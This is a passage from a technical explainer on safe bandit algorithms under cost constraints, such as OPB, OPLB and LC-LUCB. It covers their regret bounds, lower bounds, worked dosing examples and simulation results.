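Only the first policy meets the action-level constraint. Among 1,000 patients, it gives everyone a treatment with mean cost 0.1. The second policy gives about 200 patients a treatment whose mean cost is five times the limit, while the other 800 or so receive no treatment and no benefit.

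Costs also vary more under the second policy. Suppose the noise in the cost grows with the dose, as in the model of Dragazis and Pacchiano. If its standard deviation is proportional to the dose and its variance is σ² at a full dose, then a fifth of a dose has noise variance σ²/25 = 0.04σ². Giving a full dose a fifth of the time has an average noise variance of 0.2σ², five times as much. Choosing randomly between mean costs of 0.5 and 0 adds a further 0.04 to the variance.

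### Problems without intermediate actions

Many problems have no average action to play. If the arms are two drugs, a policy can give each to half the patients, but no available drug is the average of the two. Giving every patient a half dose of each would be a new treatment, with its own benefits and possible interactions. Similarly, a company can show two versions of a page to different customers, but there may be no meaningful version in between.

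Actions described by numbers can also have gaps between them. A vehicle may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, while the average of the two routes runs into it. The bandit model in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows any compact set of action vectors, including nonconvex ones, so its benchmark is the best policy, which may have to randomize.

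Afsharrad and colleagues tested their method on an action set of five separate disks in the plane, with one linear constraint. In each of 300 rounds, the policy assigned probabilities to five points and drew one of them. The average action first moved away from the best policy's average, then converged to it, and it satisfied the constraint throughout. The average may lie between the disks, where no action exists, and its safety does not establish that every point drawn was safe.

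### Unsafe draws that earn nothing extra

The policy-level constraint allows unsafe draws even when a safe action is as good as any policy. In the four-arm problem with τ = 0.2, always playing arm 4 is best and is safe. But a policy that plays arm 3 with probability 0.4 and arm 1 otherwise also meets the constraint, with expected cost 0.2, although arm 3's mean cost is 0.5. This policy earns only 0.22 per round, compared with 0.7 for arm 4, so a learner that knew the means would not use it, but one still estimating them might.

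In that case the regret at least counts the lost reward. In the dosing example no reward is lost, because a full dose one time in five earns as much on average as a fifth of a dose every time. A learner could keep giving those full doses indefinitely with zero regret and without breaking the policy-level constraint. A designer who wants to prevent this has to add a requirement, such as the action-level constraint or a rule that the learner always plays the average action. With a convex set of doses and linear reward and cost, neither requirement lowers the best achievable reward.

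## How can a learner keep each policy's expected cost below the limit?

If every mean were known, the learner could solve the linear program once and use the same policy in every round. With only estimates, it can solve the program again each round, using upper confidence bounds in place of the means. Pacchiano and colleagues call this method the Optimism-Pessimism Bandit (OPB). It is optimistic about reward because a high bound makes a little-known arm look worth trying, and pessimistic about cost because a high bound makes the same arm look high-cost.

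### How OPB works

Let arm 1 be the known safe arm. The learner knows its mean reward r₁ and its mean cost c₁ < τ. Let nₐ be the number of times the learner has played arm a so far. Each round follows the order described in the first section and uses these formulas.

1. The learner computes the average reward r̂ₐ and average cost ĉₐ that it has observed for each arm, together with a width wₐ = √(2 ln(1/δ′)/nₐ), where δ′ = δ/(4KT) for K arms and T rounds. The optimistic reward is Rₐ = r̂ₐ + α_r·wₐ and the pessimistic cost is Uₐ = ĉₐ + α_c·wₐ, where α_r and α_c are fixed numbers no smaller than 1. For the safe arm, U₁ is simply c₁.
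2. It finds the mixed policy πₜ that maximizes Σₐ π(a)·Rₐ subject to Σₐ π(a)·Uₐ ≤ τ. As before, some solution uses at most two arms.
3. It draws an arm from πₜ, observes the reward and cost, and updates that arm's averages and count. The other arms' averages stay as they were.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every true mean stays within wₐ of its estimate in all rounds. In that case c(a) ≤ Uₐ for every arm, and so

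Σₐ πₜ(a)·c(a) ≤ Σₐ πₜ(a)·Uₐ ≤ τ.

The proof uses only the cost bounds. The learner can make the reward bounds arbitrarily wide without making a violation of the policy-level constraint more likely, and OPB relies on this.

The widths are large at first. For K = 2, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the width after n plays is about 5.35/√n. An arm's width falls below 1 after 29 plays and reaches 0.2 after about 715. The formula allows for noise with a standard deviation of 1. If costs always lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality justifies widths half as large, so a learner reaches any given width with a quarter of the plays.

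### How a safe arm pays for exploration

Before the learner has played an arm, it knows only that the arm's mean cost is at most 1. If it plays that arm with probability p and the safe arm otherwise, the expected cost is at most (1 − p)·c₁ + p. This stays within the limit if

p ≤ (τ − c₁)/(1 − c₁).

This is the earlier bound for an arm of mean cost 1, applied to an arm whose cost the learner does not know. With τ = 0.1, the learner can try such an arm in 10 percent of rounds if the safe arm has mean cost 0, but in only 1.1 percent if the safe arm has mean cost 0.09. The policy meets its limit even if the new arm has the highest possible cost, because the safe arm's low cost offsets it on average.

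This allowance applies to all untried arms combined. If there are 19 of them and the safe arm has zero cost, the learner plays an untried arm in at most one round in ten, so it needs at least 190 rounds on average to play each of them once.

### What if an untried arm has zero width?

In both their 2020 paper and their later one, Pacchiano and colleagues set the width to zero for an arm that the learner has never played. Neither paper defines the arm's average, which would be zero divided by zero. If a programmer sets the average to zero as well, the arm appears to have no reward and no cost, and both of OPB's guarantees can fail.

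The learner may never explore. In the running example, arm 2 would appear to earn nothing, so the linear program would give all the probability to arm 1, which earns 0.5. The learner would never collect data on arm 2. It would lose 0.05 per round relative to the best mixed policy, so its regret would grow in proportion to T.

The policy can also break the limit. Suppose the safe arm has reward 0 and cost 0.05, and arm 2 has an optimistic reward estimate of 1 and a pessimistic cost estimate of 0.5, based on past data. If the learner pairs arm 2 with the safe arm, it can play arm 2 with probability 0.11. If it pairs arm 2 with an untried arm 3 that appears to have zero cost, it can play arm 2 with probability 0.2. The program selects the second policy, which plays arm 3 in 80 percent of rounds. If arm 3's true mean cost is 1, the policy's expected cost is at least 0.8, eight times the limit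 of 0.1.

The learner can fix both problems by setting an untried arm's pessimistic cost to 1 and computing its optimistic reward as if a single play had returned 0. The width is then √(2 ln(1/δ′)), which exceeds 1 for any reasonable δ′ and so covers every possible mean. The extra regret is at most (α_r + 1)·√(2 ln(1/δ′)) per arm, which grows much more slowly than √T. The results below assume this change.

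### Learning can increase the use of an unsafe arm

Suppose arm 1 has reward 0.5 and cost 0, as before, but the other arm has mean reward 1 and mean cost 0.3. The other arm is unsafe because its mean cost is three times the limit, τ = 0.1. The table shows how often OPB plays that arm as the cost estimate improves, assuming the arm's optimistic reward stays above 0.5.

| What the learner knows about the arm's cost | Pessimistic cost | Probability of playing the arm | True expected cost of the policy |
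|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10% | 0.03 |
| Estimate 0.3, width 0.2 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.06 |
| Estimate 0.3, width 0.1 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.075 |
| Exactly 0.3 | 0.3 | 33% | 0.10 |

Among 1,000 patients, the first policy gives the unsafe drug to about 100 and the last to about 333. The learner gives it less often at first to leave a margin for error in its cost estimate, and data remove the need for that margin. In the second row, a probability of 0.2 would meet the limit even if the arm's true mean cost were 0.5. Once the learner can rule out a mean cost that high, it plays the arm more often while staying within the limit.

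With only two arms, evidence about cost never makes OPB play the second arm less often than at the start, because the arm's pessimistic cost never needs to exceed 1. Even if the arm is certain to cost 1, OPB keeps playing it 10 percent of the time unless its reward proves too low.

### Why reward bounds must be wider than cost bounds

In an ordinary bandit, a learner can play the arm with the highest upper bound on mean reward. If the bounds hold, the chosen arm's bound is at least the best arm's true mean reward, so the regret in that round is at most the gap between the chosen arm's bound and its true mean. Each play narrows that gap. With a cost limit, this argument can fail because the learner may rule out the best policy if its cost appears to exceed the limit.

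In the example above, the best policy plays the unsafe arm one time in three and earns 0.667. Suppose the width is 0.2 and the estimates are as misleading as it allows, so that the arm's cost appears to be 0.5 and its reward 0.8. The pessimistic cost is then 0.7, and the learner can play the arm with probability at most 0.143. With α_r = 1, the optimistic reward is 1, and the chosen policy appears to earn

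0.857·0.5 + 0.143·1 = 0.571.

This is less than 0.667, so the learner's optimistic figure is too low. For that figure to reach 0.667, the arm's optimistic reward would have to be 1.67, which is 0.8 plus 4.33 times the width. This is more than the arm could really earn, but it serves only to make the learner explore.

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that one fixed value of α_r is enough in every round. Take α_c = 1 and let g = τ − c₁ be the safety gap.

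1. Let w* be the average width under the best policy π*, counting the safe arm's width as zero. The true expected cost of π* is at most τ. The estimate can add at most w* to this, and the margin adds another w*, so the pessimistic cost of π* is at most τ + 2w*.
2. If the pessimistic cost of π* is within the limit, the learner could have chosen π*, and its actual choice must have at least as high an optimistic reward. If not, consider a diluted policy that uses π* with probability q and the safe arm otherwise, with q just small enough to meet the limit. Then q ≥ g/(g + 2w*).
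3. The learner could have chosen the diluted policy, so the optimistic reward of its actual choice is at least (1 − q)·r₁ + q·[r(π*) + (α_r − 1)·w*].
4. This is at least r(π*) if q·(α_r − 1)·w* ≥ (1 − q)·(r(π*) − r₁). Since (1 − q)/q ≤ 2w*/g, the width cancels, and it is enough that α_r ≥ 1 + 2(r(π*) − r₁)/g.

In the example, the last formula gives 1 + 2·0.167/0.1 = 4.33, the same value as before. The learner does not know r(π*), but it knows that no mean reward exceeds 1, so it can use

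α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r₁)/(τ − c₁).

This equals 11 in the example. Wider cost bounds would not help, because they would exclude more policies and require an even larger α_r.

In their 2020 proof, Pacchiano and colleagues did not count the reward that the safe arm earns in the diluted policy. The proof therefore needed α_r = 1 + 2/(τ − c₁), which is 21 in the example, regardless of the safe arm's reward.

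### How much reward does learning cost?

Once optimism holds, the regret in a round is at most α_r + 1 times the average width under the policy. The widths shrink like 1/√n, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n. The total is largest when the plays are spread evenly over the K arms, which gives a bound proportional to √(KT). A second term covers the difference between the average width under a policy and the width of the arm drawn from it. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

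regret ≤ [1 + 2(1 − r₁)/(τ − c₁)] · [2√(2KTL) + 4√(T·ln(2/δ)·L)], where L = ln(4KT/δ).

Their supporting steps actually give 2 instead of 1 at the start of the first bracket, which does not affect the rate.

The bound grows with the ratio (1 − r₁)/(τ − c₁). A small safety gap leaves little room to explore, and a safe arm with a low mean reward loses more reward each time it is played. In the running example the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5. It would be 50 with a safety gap of 0.01, and only 0.5 if the safe arm had mean reward 0.95 and the original gap. The theorem shows that learning gets harder as this ratio grows, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse.

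The constants are too large for the bound to be very useful for short runs. In the running example, a learner that always plays arm 1 has regret 0.05T. With δ = 0.05, OPB's bound is larger than that until the run exceeds 150 million rounds. The theorem does establish that OPB's average regret per round tends to zero, whereas the average stays at 0.05 for a learner that always plays arm 1.

If the safe arm's means are unknown, the learner can first play it until its average cost plus three confidence widths is below τ. This takes between 8 and 32 times ln(2T/δ)/(τ − c₁)² rounds if the confidence bounds hold and the arm's mean cost takes longer to estimate than its mean reward. For a safety gap τ − c₁ of 0.1, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, even the lower figure is about 10,300 rounds, so the learner would play the safe arm for the entire run. With several cost limits, the smallest safety gap replaces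 τ − c₁ in the bound.

### OPLB and the difficulty of the linear version

OPB learns about each arm separately. In a linear bandit, playing one action also gives information about others, because the mean reward θ·x and mean cost μ·x of every action x depend on the same two unknown vectors, θ and μ, each with d entries. The Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit (OPLB) estimates both vectors by regularized least squares, then builds an ellipsoid around each estimate that is likely to contain the true vector. Because the learner knows the safe action's cost, it has to estimate μ only in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to that action.

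Since only a policy's average action z matters in the linear case, OPLB can search for the best z directly. Leaving out the adjustment for the known safe cost, it solves this problem in each round:

maximize θ̂·z + α_r·β‖z‖

subject to μ̂·z + β‖z‖ ≤ τ, with z in the convex hull of the action set.

Here β sets the size of the ellipsoids, and the norm ‖z‖ is small in directions that the learner has often tried. The learner then draws an action from a policy with average z. The same dilution argument proves optimism. The regret is of order (1 + (1 − r₁)/(τ − c₁))·d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Treating K separate arms as a linear bandit with K features would give a regret bound that grows as K√T, which is larger than OPB's by a factor of √K, or about 4.5 for 20 arms.

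The main difficulty in computing z is maximizing the norm in the objective. The norm is convex, so its largest values lie on the boundary. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, and each may be a local maximum. Afsharrad and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard for some action sets even without a cost limit. Pacchiano and colleagues locate the bottleneck in finding the set of permissible policies, but the values of z that meet the cost limit form a convex set, which is usually manageable. OPB avoids maximizing the norm by using the average of the arms' widths, which is linear in the probabilities, instead of the width of the average action.

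Afsharrad and colleagues offer two ways to avoid the problem. The first replaces the ellipsoid for θ with a larger, diamond-shaped region with only 2d corners. The objective is linear for each corner, so the learner solves one convex problem per corner and takes the best answer. The larger region raises the regret bound by a factor of √d.

The second method uses the cost limit to replace the objective with a linear upper bound. Every permissible z satisfies β‖z‖ ≤ τ − μ̂·z, so the objective is at most θ̂·z + α_r·(τ − μ̂·z), which is easy to maximize. If the constraint holds with equality at the solution, the bound equals the original objective there and the solution is exact. Otherwise the learner uses the first method. In 1,000 simulated runs of 2,000 rounds, with the unit disk as the action set, the combined method had slightly lower average regret than the first method alone. Regret was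 similar in most runs, but far lower for the combined method in a separate cluster.

### OPNLB for nonlinear rewards and costs

The Optimistic-Pessimistic Nonlinear Bandit (OPNLB) does not require the reward and cost functions to be linear. The learner starts with known classes of possible reward and cost functions and keeps the functions that fit the data well enough. A policy's pessimistic cost is the highest expected cost under any remaining cost function. Its optimistic reward is the highest expected reward under any remaining reward function, plus a bonus. The bonus is (1 − r₁)/(τ − c₁) times the difference between the policy's highest and lowest expected costs under the remaining cost functions.

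OPNLB thus adds uncertainty about cost directly to the reward, whereas OPB widens the reward bounds. As a result, only the cost part of OPNLB's regret bound contains the ratio (1 − r₁)/(τ − c₁). Both parts grow with √T and with the square root of the eluder dimension, a measure of how hard a class of functions is to learn. This dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action can reveal something the earlier ones did not.

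The method works because a learner can always mix policies by changing probabilities, even when no action lies between two others. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open how to compute the chosen policy efficiently.

### Could a better algorithm avoid the dependence on the safety gap?

No algorithm can avoid it entirely. For K arms under the policy-level constraint, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that every algorithm has, on some problem, a regret of at least

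max{ √((K − 1)T)/27, (1 − r₁)/(21(τ − c₁)²) },

provided that the run is long enough. The first term applies even without a cost limit. The second is the price of safety, and it comes from two problems that a learner can tell apart only by playing an arm that may be a poor choice.

Both problems have τ = 0.1, a safe arm with zero cost and reward 0.3, and normal noise with standard deviation 1. They have the following means.

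| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost in problem A | Mean cost in problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safe) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

In problem A, the best policy plays arm 2 one time in three and arm 1 otherwise, and earns 0.533. Arm 4 has the same cost as arm 2 and a lower reward, so each play of it loses 0.4. In problem B, arm 4 has zero cost, and a learner that keeps playing arm 1 half the time loses at least 0.15 per round. The learner therefore has to find out which problem it faces. The problems differ only in arm 4's cost, by 0.3, so the learner needs at least 1/0.3², or about 11, plays of arm 4 to detect the difference through the noise. In problem A, it loses about 4.4 in reward on those plays, somewhat more than the 3.3 the theorem gives.

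In general, the difference between the two costs is 3(τ − c₁), so the number of plays needed grows with 1/(τ − c₁)². (The published proof names always playing arm 4 as the best policy in problem B. Mixing arms 4 and 2 earns 0.733 instead of 0.6, but the loss of 0.15 per round is the same under the correct benchmark.)

The linear bandit under the action-level constraint has a similar lower bound, with d√T/(8e²) as its first term and the same second term. The proof uses the set of all mixed policies over d arms as the action set, so choosing an action amounts to choosing a policy, and the same pair of problems applies. The upper bound for LC-LUCB, Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for that constraint, also has the same ratio as OPLB's.

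The second term applies only to runs of at least about 22/(τ − c₁)² rounds. At that length, the term matches OPB's upper bound in its dependence on r₁ and the safety gap. In much longer runs, the lower bound grows like √(KT), while the upper bound is larger by the factor containing the gap. The two results leave open whether a small gap must keep adding regret throughout the run or only adds a fixed amount of regret at the start. If the gap is as small as a constant times 1/√T, and the safe arm's reward is at most one half, the regret must grow in proportion to T.

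### What did the simulations find?

Pacchiano and colleagues first tested OPB on random problems with 5, 10 and 20 arms. The safe arm had zero reward and zero cost. They drew the other arms' mean rewards and costs uniformly between 0 and 1, and every observed reward or cost was either 0 or 1. They averaged the regret over 10 random problems for each combination of number of arms and cost limit (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Regret was higher when the limit was lower. They describe regret as growing inversely with the safety gap, although three limits are too few to establish an exact relation.

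Their second test used the four-arm problem from the previous section, averaging 10 runs for each of its four limits, from 0.8 down to 0.2. Regret again rose as the limit fell, the average cost stayed within the limit, and the reward approached the best possible. OPB could not have learned this reliably if it had treated untried arms as having zero reward, so the code presumably used a different starting rule than the paper gives.

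Always playing arm 4 is best at all four limits, so changing the limit only changes how hard the problem is to learn. Suppose the learner has estimated arm 4's cost correctly as 0.2, with a width of 0.05. At τ = 0.8 it can play arm 4 in every round. At τ = 0.2 the pessimistic cost of 0.25 is above the limit. If the learner plays arm 1 the rest of the time, it can play arm 4 in only 80 percent of rounds, and its expected reward is 0.58 instead of 0.7. The theorem's α_r also rises from 3.25 to 10, which makes the learner explore more.

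The cost plots show averages over runs, not the mean costs of the individual arms drawn. At τ = 0.2, arms 2 and 3 are both unsafe, and OPB has to play them to learn about them. The paper does not report how often OPB played these arms, and it does not compare OPB with an algorithm that must choose a safe action in every round.

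## How can a learner explore when every action must be safe?

A learner cannot explore under this constraint if the arms are unrelated. OPB plays an unknown arm occasionally and relies on the safe arm's low cost to keep the average within the limit. The action-level constraint rules this out, because in some rounds the learner would play an arm that might be unsafe. As Pacchiano and colleagues point out, playing the safe arm gives no information about the other arms, so the learner has no safe way to learn their costs.

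Two problems show how much reward this loses. In both, the limit is 0.1, arm 1 is the known safe arm with mean reward 0.5 and mean cost 0, and arm 2 has mean reward 1. Arm 2 always costs 0 in problem A and always costs 1 in problem B. Until the learner plays arm 2, its data look the same in both problems, so it has the same probability of ever playing arm 2. If the learner guarantees safe actions in all rounds with probability 1 − δ, this probability is at most δ in problem B, and therefore also in problem A, where arm 2 is the best safe action. For δ = 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, the expected regret in problem A is at least 0.95·0.5·1,000 = 475. Always playing arm 1 has a regret of 500, so no algorithm with this guarantee can do much better in problem A than never exploring.

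The obstacle is that the arms' costs are unrelated. Suppose instead that two drugs share an ingredient, and the learner knows that their mean costs are either 0.02 and 0.05 or 0.08 and 0.9. With τ = 0.1, drug 1 is safe in both cases, and the learner can eventually infer from its observed costs whether drug 2 is safe too. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove a general result of this kind for finitely many actions. They assume that any two candidate cost functions differ by at least Δ₀ on some action that is safe from the start. The learner plays safe actions until only one candidate fits the data, and the regret bound for this learning grows with 1/Δ₀.

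### Small steps from a known safe action

Most action-level algorithms assume that the mean cost is a linear function of the action. The learner can then take small steps away from the safe action to learn about the cost of larger steps in the same direction. To ensure that these small steps are available, Pacchiano and colleagues require the set of actions to be star-convex around the safe action, which means that it contains the whole line segment from the safe action to every other action in the set.

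Every convex set that contains the safe action is star-convex around it, but some non-convex sets are too. For example, suppose a doctor can give any one of several drugs at any dose but cannot combine them, and the safe action is no treatment. The set of allowed treatments is star-convex around no treatment, but it is not convex because it excludes combinations of two drugs.

Suppose the actions form a single segment, so that each action is a number x between 0 and 1, where x = 0 is the safe action and the mean cost is μx. The learner knows that the rate μ is at most 1, but not its value. If the mean cost may not exceed τ = 0.2, the learner can begin with x = 0.2, because the mean cost is then at most 0.2 even if μ = 1. If the observed costs lower its upper estimate of μ to 0.4, it can go as far as x = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Once the upper estimate is 0.2 or less, it can choose any x from 0 to 1.

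If the safe action has mean cost c₀ and the far end of the segment may cost up to 1, the first step can cover at most

(τ − c₀)/(1 − c₀)

of the segment. The same formula gave the probability with which OPB can play an untried arm. In the example, the policy-level constraint permits the full step in one round out of five, while the action-level constraint permits a fifth of the step in every round.

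Small steps also provide less information. If the cost noise is the same at every step, the precision of the estimate of μ grows with the sum of the squared steps. A learner that always takes a fifth of the full step adds 0.2² = 0.04 per round. A learner that takes the full step one time in five adds 0.2·1² = 0.2 per round on average, so it learns μ five times as fast. Suppose μ = 0.2, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the learner uses a margin of two standard errors. It needs 25 rounds at x = 0.2 to bring its upper estimate down to 0.4, but only one round at x = 1.

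None of this works without a positive safety gap. In an example from Sridharan and Yoo, the safe action's cost is exactly at the limit, and a step in any direction might raise it. The learner can be certain only that the safe action is within the limit, so it must keep playing that action. Its cost is the same under every candidate cost function, so the learner never finds out which candidate is correct or whether another action is safe.

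Gaps in the segment cause a different difficulty. Suppose the only available steps are those up to 0.1 and a single step of 0.5. The learner can still estimate μ from the small steps, but the largest permitted step jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 when the upper estimate reaches 0.4. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this sensitivity in Markov decision processes. When the sets are star-convex, small changes in the estimated costs change the set of permitted actions only slightly. Without star-convexity, they can change it drastically, and the paper's method then needs a separate phase of pure exploration. Star-convexity is therefore convenient but not always necessary. However, if the steps up to 0.1 were also missing, the learner could not begin.

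### How LC-LUCB chooses an action

Linear Constraint Linear UCB (LC-LUCB), Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for the action-level constraint, applies this procedure in many directions at once. As in OPLB, action x has mean reward θ·x and mean cost μ·x, where θ and μ are unknown d-dimensional vectors. The action set may change between rounds, but it must always contain the safe action and be star-convex around it. For simplicity, let the safe action be the zero vector. Each round has four steps.

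1. The learner estimates θ and μ from past rounds by regularized least squares. It also computes the matrix Vₜ, which is λI plus the sum of xₛxₛᵀ over all past actions xₛ. This matrix records how far and how often the learner has gone in each direction.
2. For each action, it computes a width wₜ(x) = βₜ·√(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x). The pessimistic cost is Uₜ(x) = μ̂·x + wₜ(x), and the optimistic reward is Rₜ(x) = θ̂·x + α_r·wₜ(x).
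3. It discards every action whose pessimistic cost is above τ. The safe action always remains.
4. It plays the remaining action with the highest optimistic reward, then observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost.

The factor βₜ comes from a standard confidence bound for linear regression:

βₜ = σ·√(d·ln((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + S·√λ.

Here σ measures the noise, L is the maximum length of an action, and S is an upper bound on the lengths of θ and μ. On a single segment, the width becomes βₜ·x/√(λ + Σₛ xₛ²), which is proportional to the step x and shrinks as the sum of squared steps grows, as in the example above.

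With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated cost of every action is within wₜ(x) of its true mean in all rounds. The action that the learner plays then satisfies

μ·xₜ ≤ Uₜ(xₜ) ≤ τ.

LC-LUCB makes no random draw, so this applies to the action itself. If there are several cost limits, the learner keeps only the actions that pass this test for every limit.

### What does LC-LUCB lose while it learns?

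In early rounds, the learner may discard the best safe action x* because its pessimistic cost is above τ. Star-convexity guarantees a substitute, the action γx* that lies part of the way from the safe action to x*. Suppose x* costs exactly τ and the learner's estimate is too high by the full width w. The pessimistic cost is then τ + 2w, and the learner can go

γ = τ/(τ + 2w)

of the way. With τ = 0.2 and w = 0.2, this is one third.

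The reward bounds must be wide enough to make up for the missing two thirds. The dilution argument for OPB applies here with a shorter step in place of a diluted policy, and it gives the same factor, α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), where r₀ and c₀ are the safe action's mean reward and cost. The regret after T rounds is then at most

(α_r + 1)·β_T·√(2dT·ln(1 + TL²/λ)).

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·d√T. The published theorem has α_r instead of α_r + 1, which does not affect the rate.

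The bound's constants are large. For example, the bound after a million rounds is about 606,000, or 0.61 per round, when d = 2, δ = 0.05, the safety gap is 0.2, the safe action has zero reward, and σ, λ, L and S are all 1. No mean reward exceeds 1 in this example.

The choice in step 4 can be as hard to compute as OPLB's, for the same reason. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this problem for sets made of finitely many segments, such as the drugs that a doctor cannot combine. On each segment, the learner finds the longest permitted step by a simple search. The optimistic reward is convex, so its maximum on a segment is at one of the two ends, and the learner compares only the safe action and one candidate per segment. The stricter constraint is therefore easier to compute with on these sets than OPLB's, which doesn't allow this shortcut because the averages of OPLB's policies fill the convex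 hull of the segments.

### Other ways to keep every action safe

Safe-LUCB, an algorithm Amani and colleagues proposed in 2019, solves a harder version of the problem in which the learner never observes the cost. The learner knows only that the cost depends on the same unknown vector as the reward, through a known matrix, so it has to infer the cost from the rewards.

The algorithm's regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3) because it begins with a phase of random safe actions. A phase of T′ rounds adds regret proportional to T′. The remaining uncertainty about the boundary of the safe set shrinks like 1/√T′ and can add regret of up to order T/√T′ over the remaining rounds. Ignoring constants, the two losses are equal when T′ = T^(2/3), which is 10,000 rounds out of a million.

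If the best safe action's cost is below the limit by a known amount, the length of the opening phase only needs to grow with the logarithm of T. The best action is then available in all later rounds, and the regret falls to order √T. LC-LUCB needs no opening phase because it observes costs and uses wider reward bounds. Its √T rate does not carry over directly to the problem with unobserved costs, except in special cases.

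Khezeli and Bitar require the mean reward to stay above a floor instead of limiting a separate cost. Their algorithm, Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation (SEGE), explores by combining a known baseline action with a random one. The further the baseline's reward is above the floor, the further SEGE can move from the baseline. As SEGE learns that better actions are safe, it explores from the one with the highest lower bound on its reward. It plays the action that looks best only if a lower bound on that action's reward is above the floor. Even then, it still explores in some rounds to control how fast it gathers information.

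SEGE's expected regret is of order √T·log T. But its constraint is a reward floor set below the baseline's reward. The action with the highest reward always meets this floor, whereas a separate cost limit can exclude that action.

A learner can also randomize safely. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) adapts Thompson sampling, which adds random noise to the reward estimate and plays the best action for the altered estimate. The adapted algorithm, Safe-LTS, considers only actions whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit, so it plays a safe action whatever noise it draws.

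Because the permitted set is small at first, the noise must be larger than in ordinary Thompson sampling by a factor of 1 + 2LS/τ. With L = S = 1 and τ = 0.2, this factor is 11, the same as α_r for a safe action with zero reward and cost. Safe-LTS requires a convex set of actions that contains the origin. Its regret is of order d^(3/2)·√T, larger than LC-LUCB's by a factor of √d, but each round requires solving only a convex optimization problem.

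S-COLTS, an algorithm that Gangrade and Saligrama introduced in 2025, further reduces the computation in each round. It adds noise to the cost estimates as well as the reward estimate and finds the best action under these noisy estimates. This action may be unsafe, so the learner shortens the step from the known safe action until the pessimistic cost is within τ. The optimization has only linear constraints, whereas Safe-LTS optimizes over a region with the curved boundary that the widths create.

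In S-COLTS, the learner draws one random noise vector, adds a scaled version of it to the reward estimate and subtracts it from each cost estimate. With a constant probability, the best action then meets the cost limits under the altered estimates, and its altered reward estimate is higher than its true reward. With this shared noise, the regret bound grows only logarithmically with the number of cost limits, whereas according to Gangrade and Saligrama, existing analyses of independent noise give bounds that grow exponentially.

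### Choosing a direction first

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, treat the problem as finding the best direction and then going as far in it as the limit allows. Their algorithm, ROFUL, uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost to select an action that could be best. It then scales that action down until a pessimistic estimate of its cost is within the limit.

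An example shows how this differs from LC-LUCB's fixed factor α_r. Suppose τ = 0.2, no treatment is the safe action, and the learner knows drug A exactly. A full dose of A has reward 0.8 and cost 0.4, so half a dose is safe and earns 0.4. The learner estimates that a full dose of drug B has reward 0.3 and cost 0.5, each with a width of 0.1. At best, a full dose of B has reward 0.4 and cost 0.4, so the largest safe dose would be half, which would earn only 0.2.

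ROFUL therefore chooses A. LC-LUCB uses α_r = 11, so its optimistic reward for a full dose of B is 0.3 + 11·0.1 = 1.4. The pessimistic cost of 0.6 permits a third of a dose, which has an optimistic reward of 0.47. LC-LUCB therefore plays B, although the data already show that A is better. LC-LUCB's fixed factor has to cover the worst case, whereas ROFUL's estimates of how large a dose might be safe improve with the data.

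ROFUL's general regret bound is of order d√T/τ. Hutchinson and colleagues also study problems in which every safe action in a wrong direction earns at least Δ less than the best one. On these problems, ROFUL chooses a wrong direction in about d²·log²(T)/(τ²Δ²) rounds. If the learner knows Δ, it can then concentrate on a single direction, and the part of the regret that grows with √T no longer depends on d.

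The Safe-PE algorithm, designed for sets of finitely many segments, eliminates poor directions in phases of doubling length. Its regret is of order √(dT)/τ² when the number of segments is much smaller than 2^d. The table lists the regret bounds without logarithmic factors and, for Safe-LUCB and SEGE, gives only the dependence on T.

| Algorithm | Set of actions | What the learner observes | Order of regret |
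|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | Convex | Reward only | T^(2/3), or √T if the best action is below the limit by a known amount |
| SEGE | Ellipsoid | Reward, which must stay above a floor | √T |
| Safe-LTS | Convex, contains the origin | Reward and cost | d^(3/2)·√T/τ |
| S-COLTS | Convex | Reward and cost | (1 + (r(a*) − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·d^(3/2)·√T |
| LC-LUCB | Star-convex | Reward and cost | (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·d√T |
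| ROFUL | Star-convex | Reward and cost | d√T/τ |
| Safe-PE | Finitely many segments | Reward and cost | √(dT)/τ² |

### What did the simulations find?

Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS in two sets of simulations. The first set used 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. The safe action was the zero vector, and the other actions lay on segments, one for each dimension. They set the cost limit τ to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and averaged 10 runs for each combination of dimension and limit. LC-LUCB met the constraint and had lower regret than Safe-LTS in every case, and learning was slower under lower limits. In ten dimensions with τ = 0.8, the cost levelled off below the limit because the best action overall costs less than 0.561.

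The regret guarantee for Safe-LTS does not apply to these segments because they do not form a convex set. The second set of simulations used the unit ball in 5 and 10 dimensions, which is convex, with randomly drawn reward vectors, cost vectors and limits. To make LC-LUCB's choice computable, the researchers replaced the ball with segments in randomly sampled directions. LC-LUCB again had lower regret over 10 runs.

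The result conflicts with an argument by Moradipari and colleagues, who reported that Safe-LTS performed better than earlier algorithms based on upper confidence bounds. They attributed this to Safe-LTS's random noise, which helps expand the set of actions known to be safe. LC-LUCB is also based on upper confidence bounds, but it is newer than the algorithms in their comparison.

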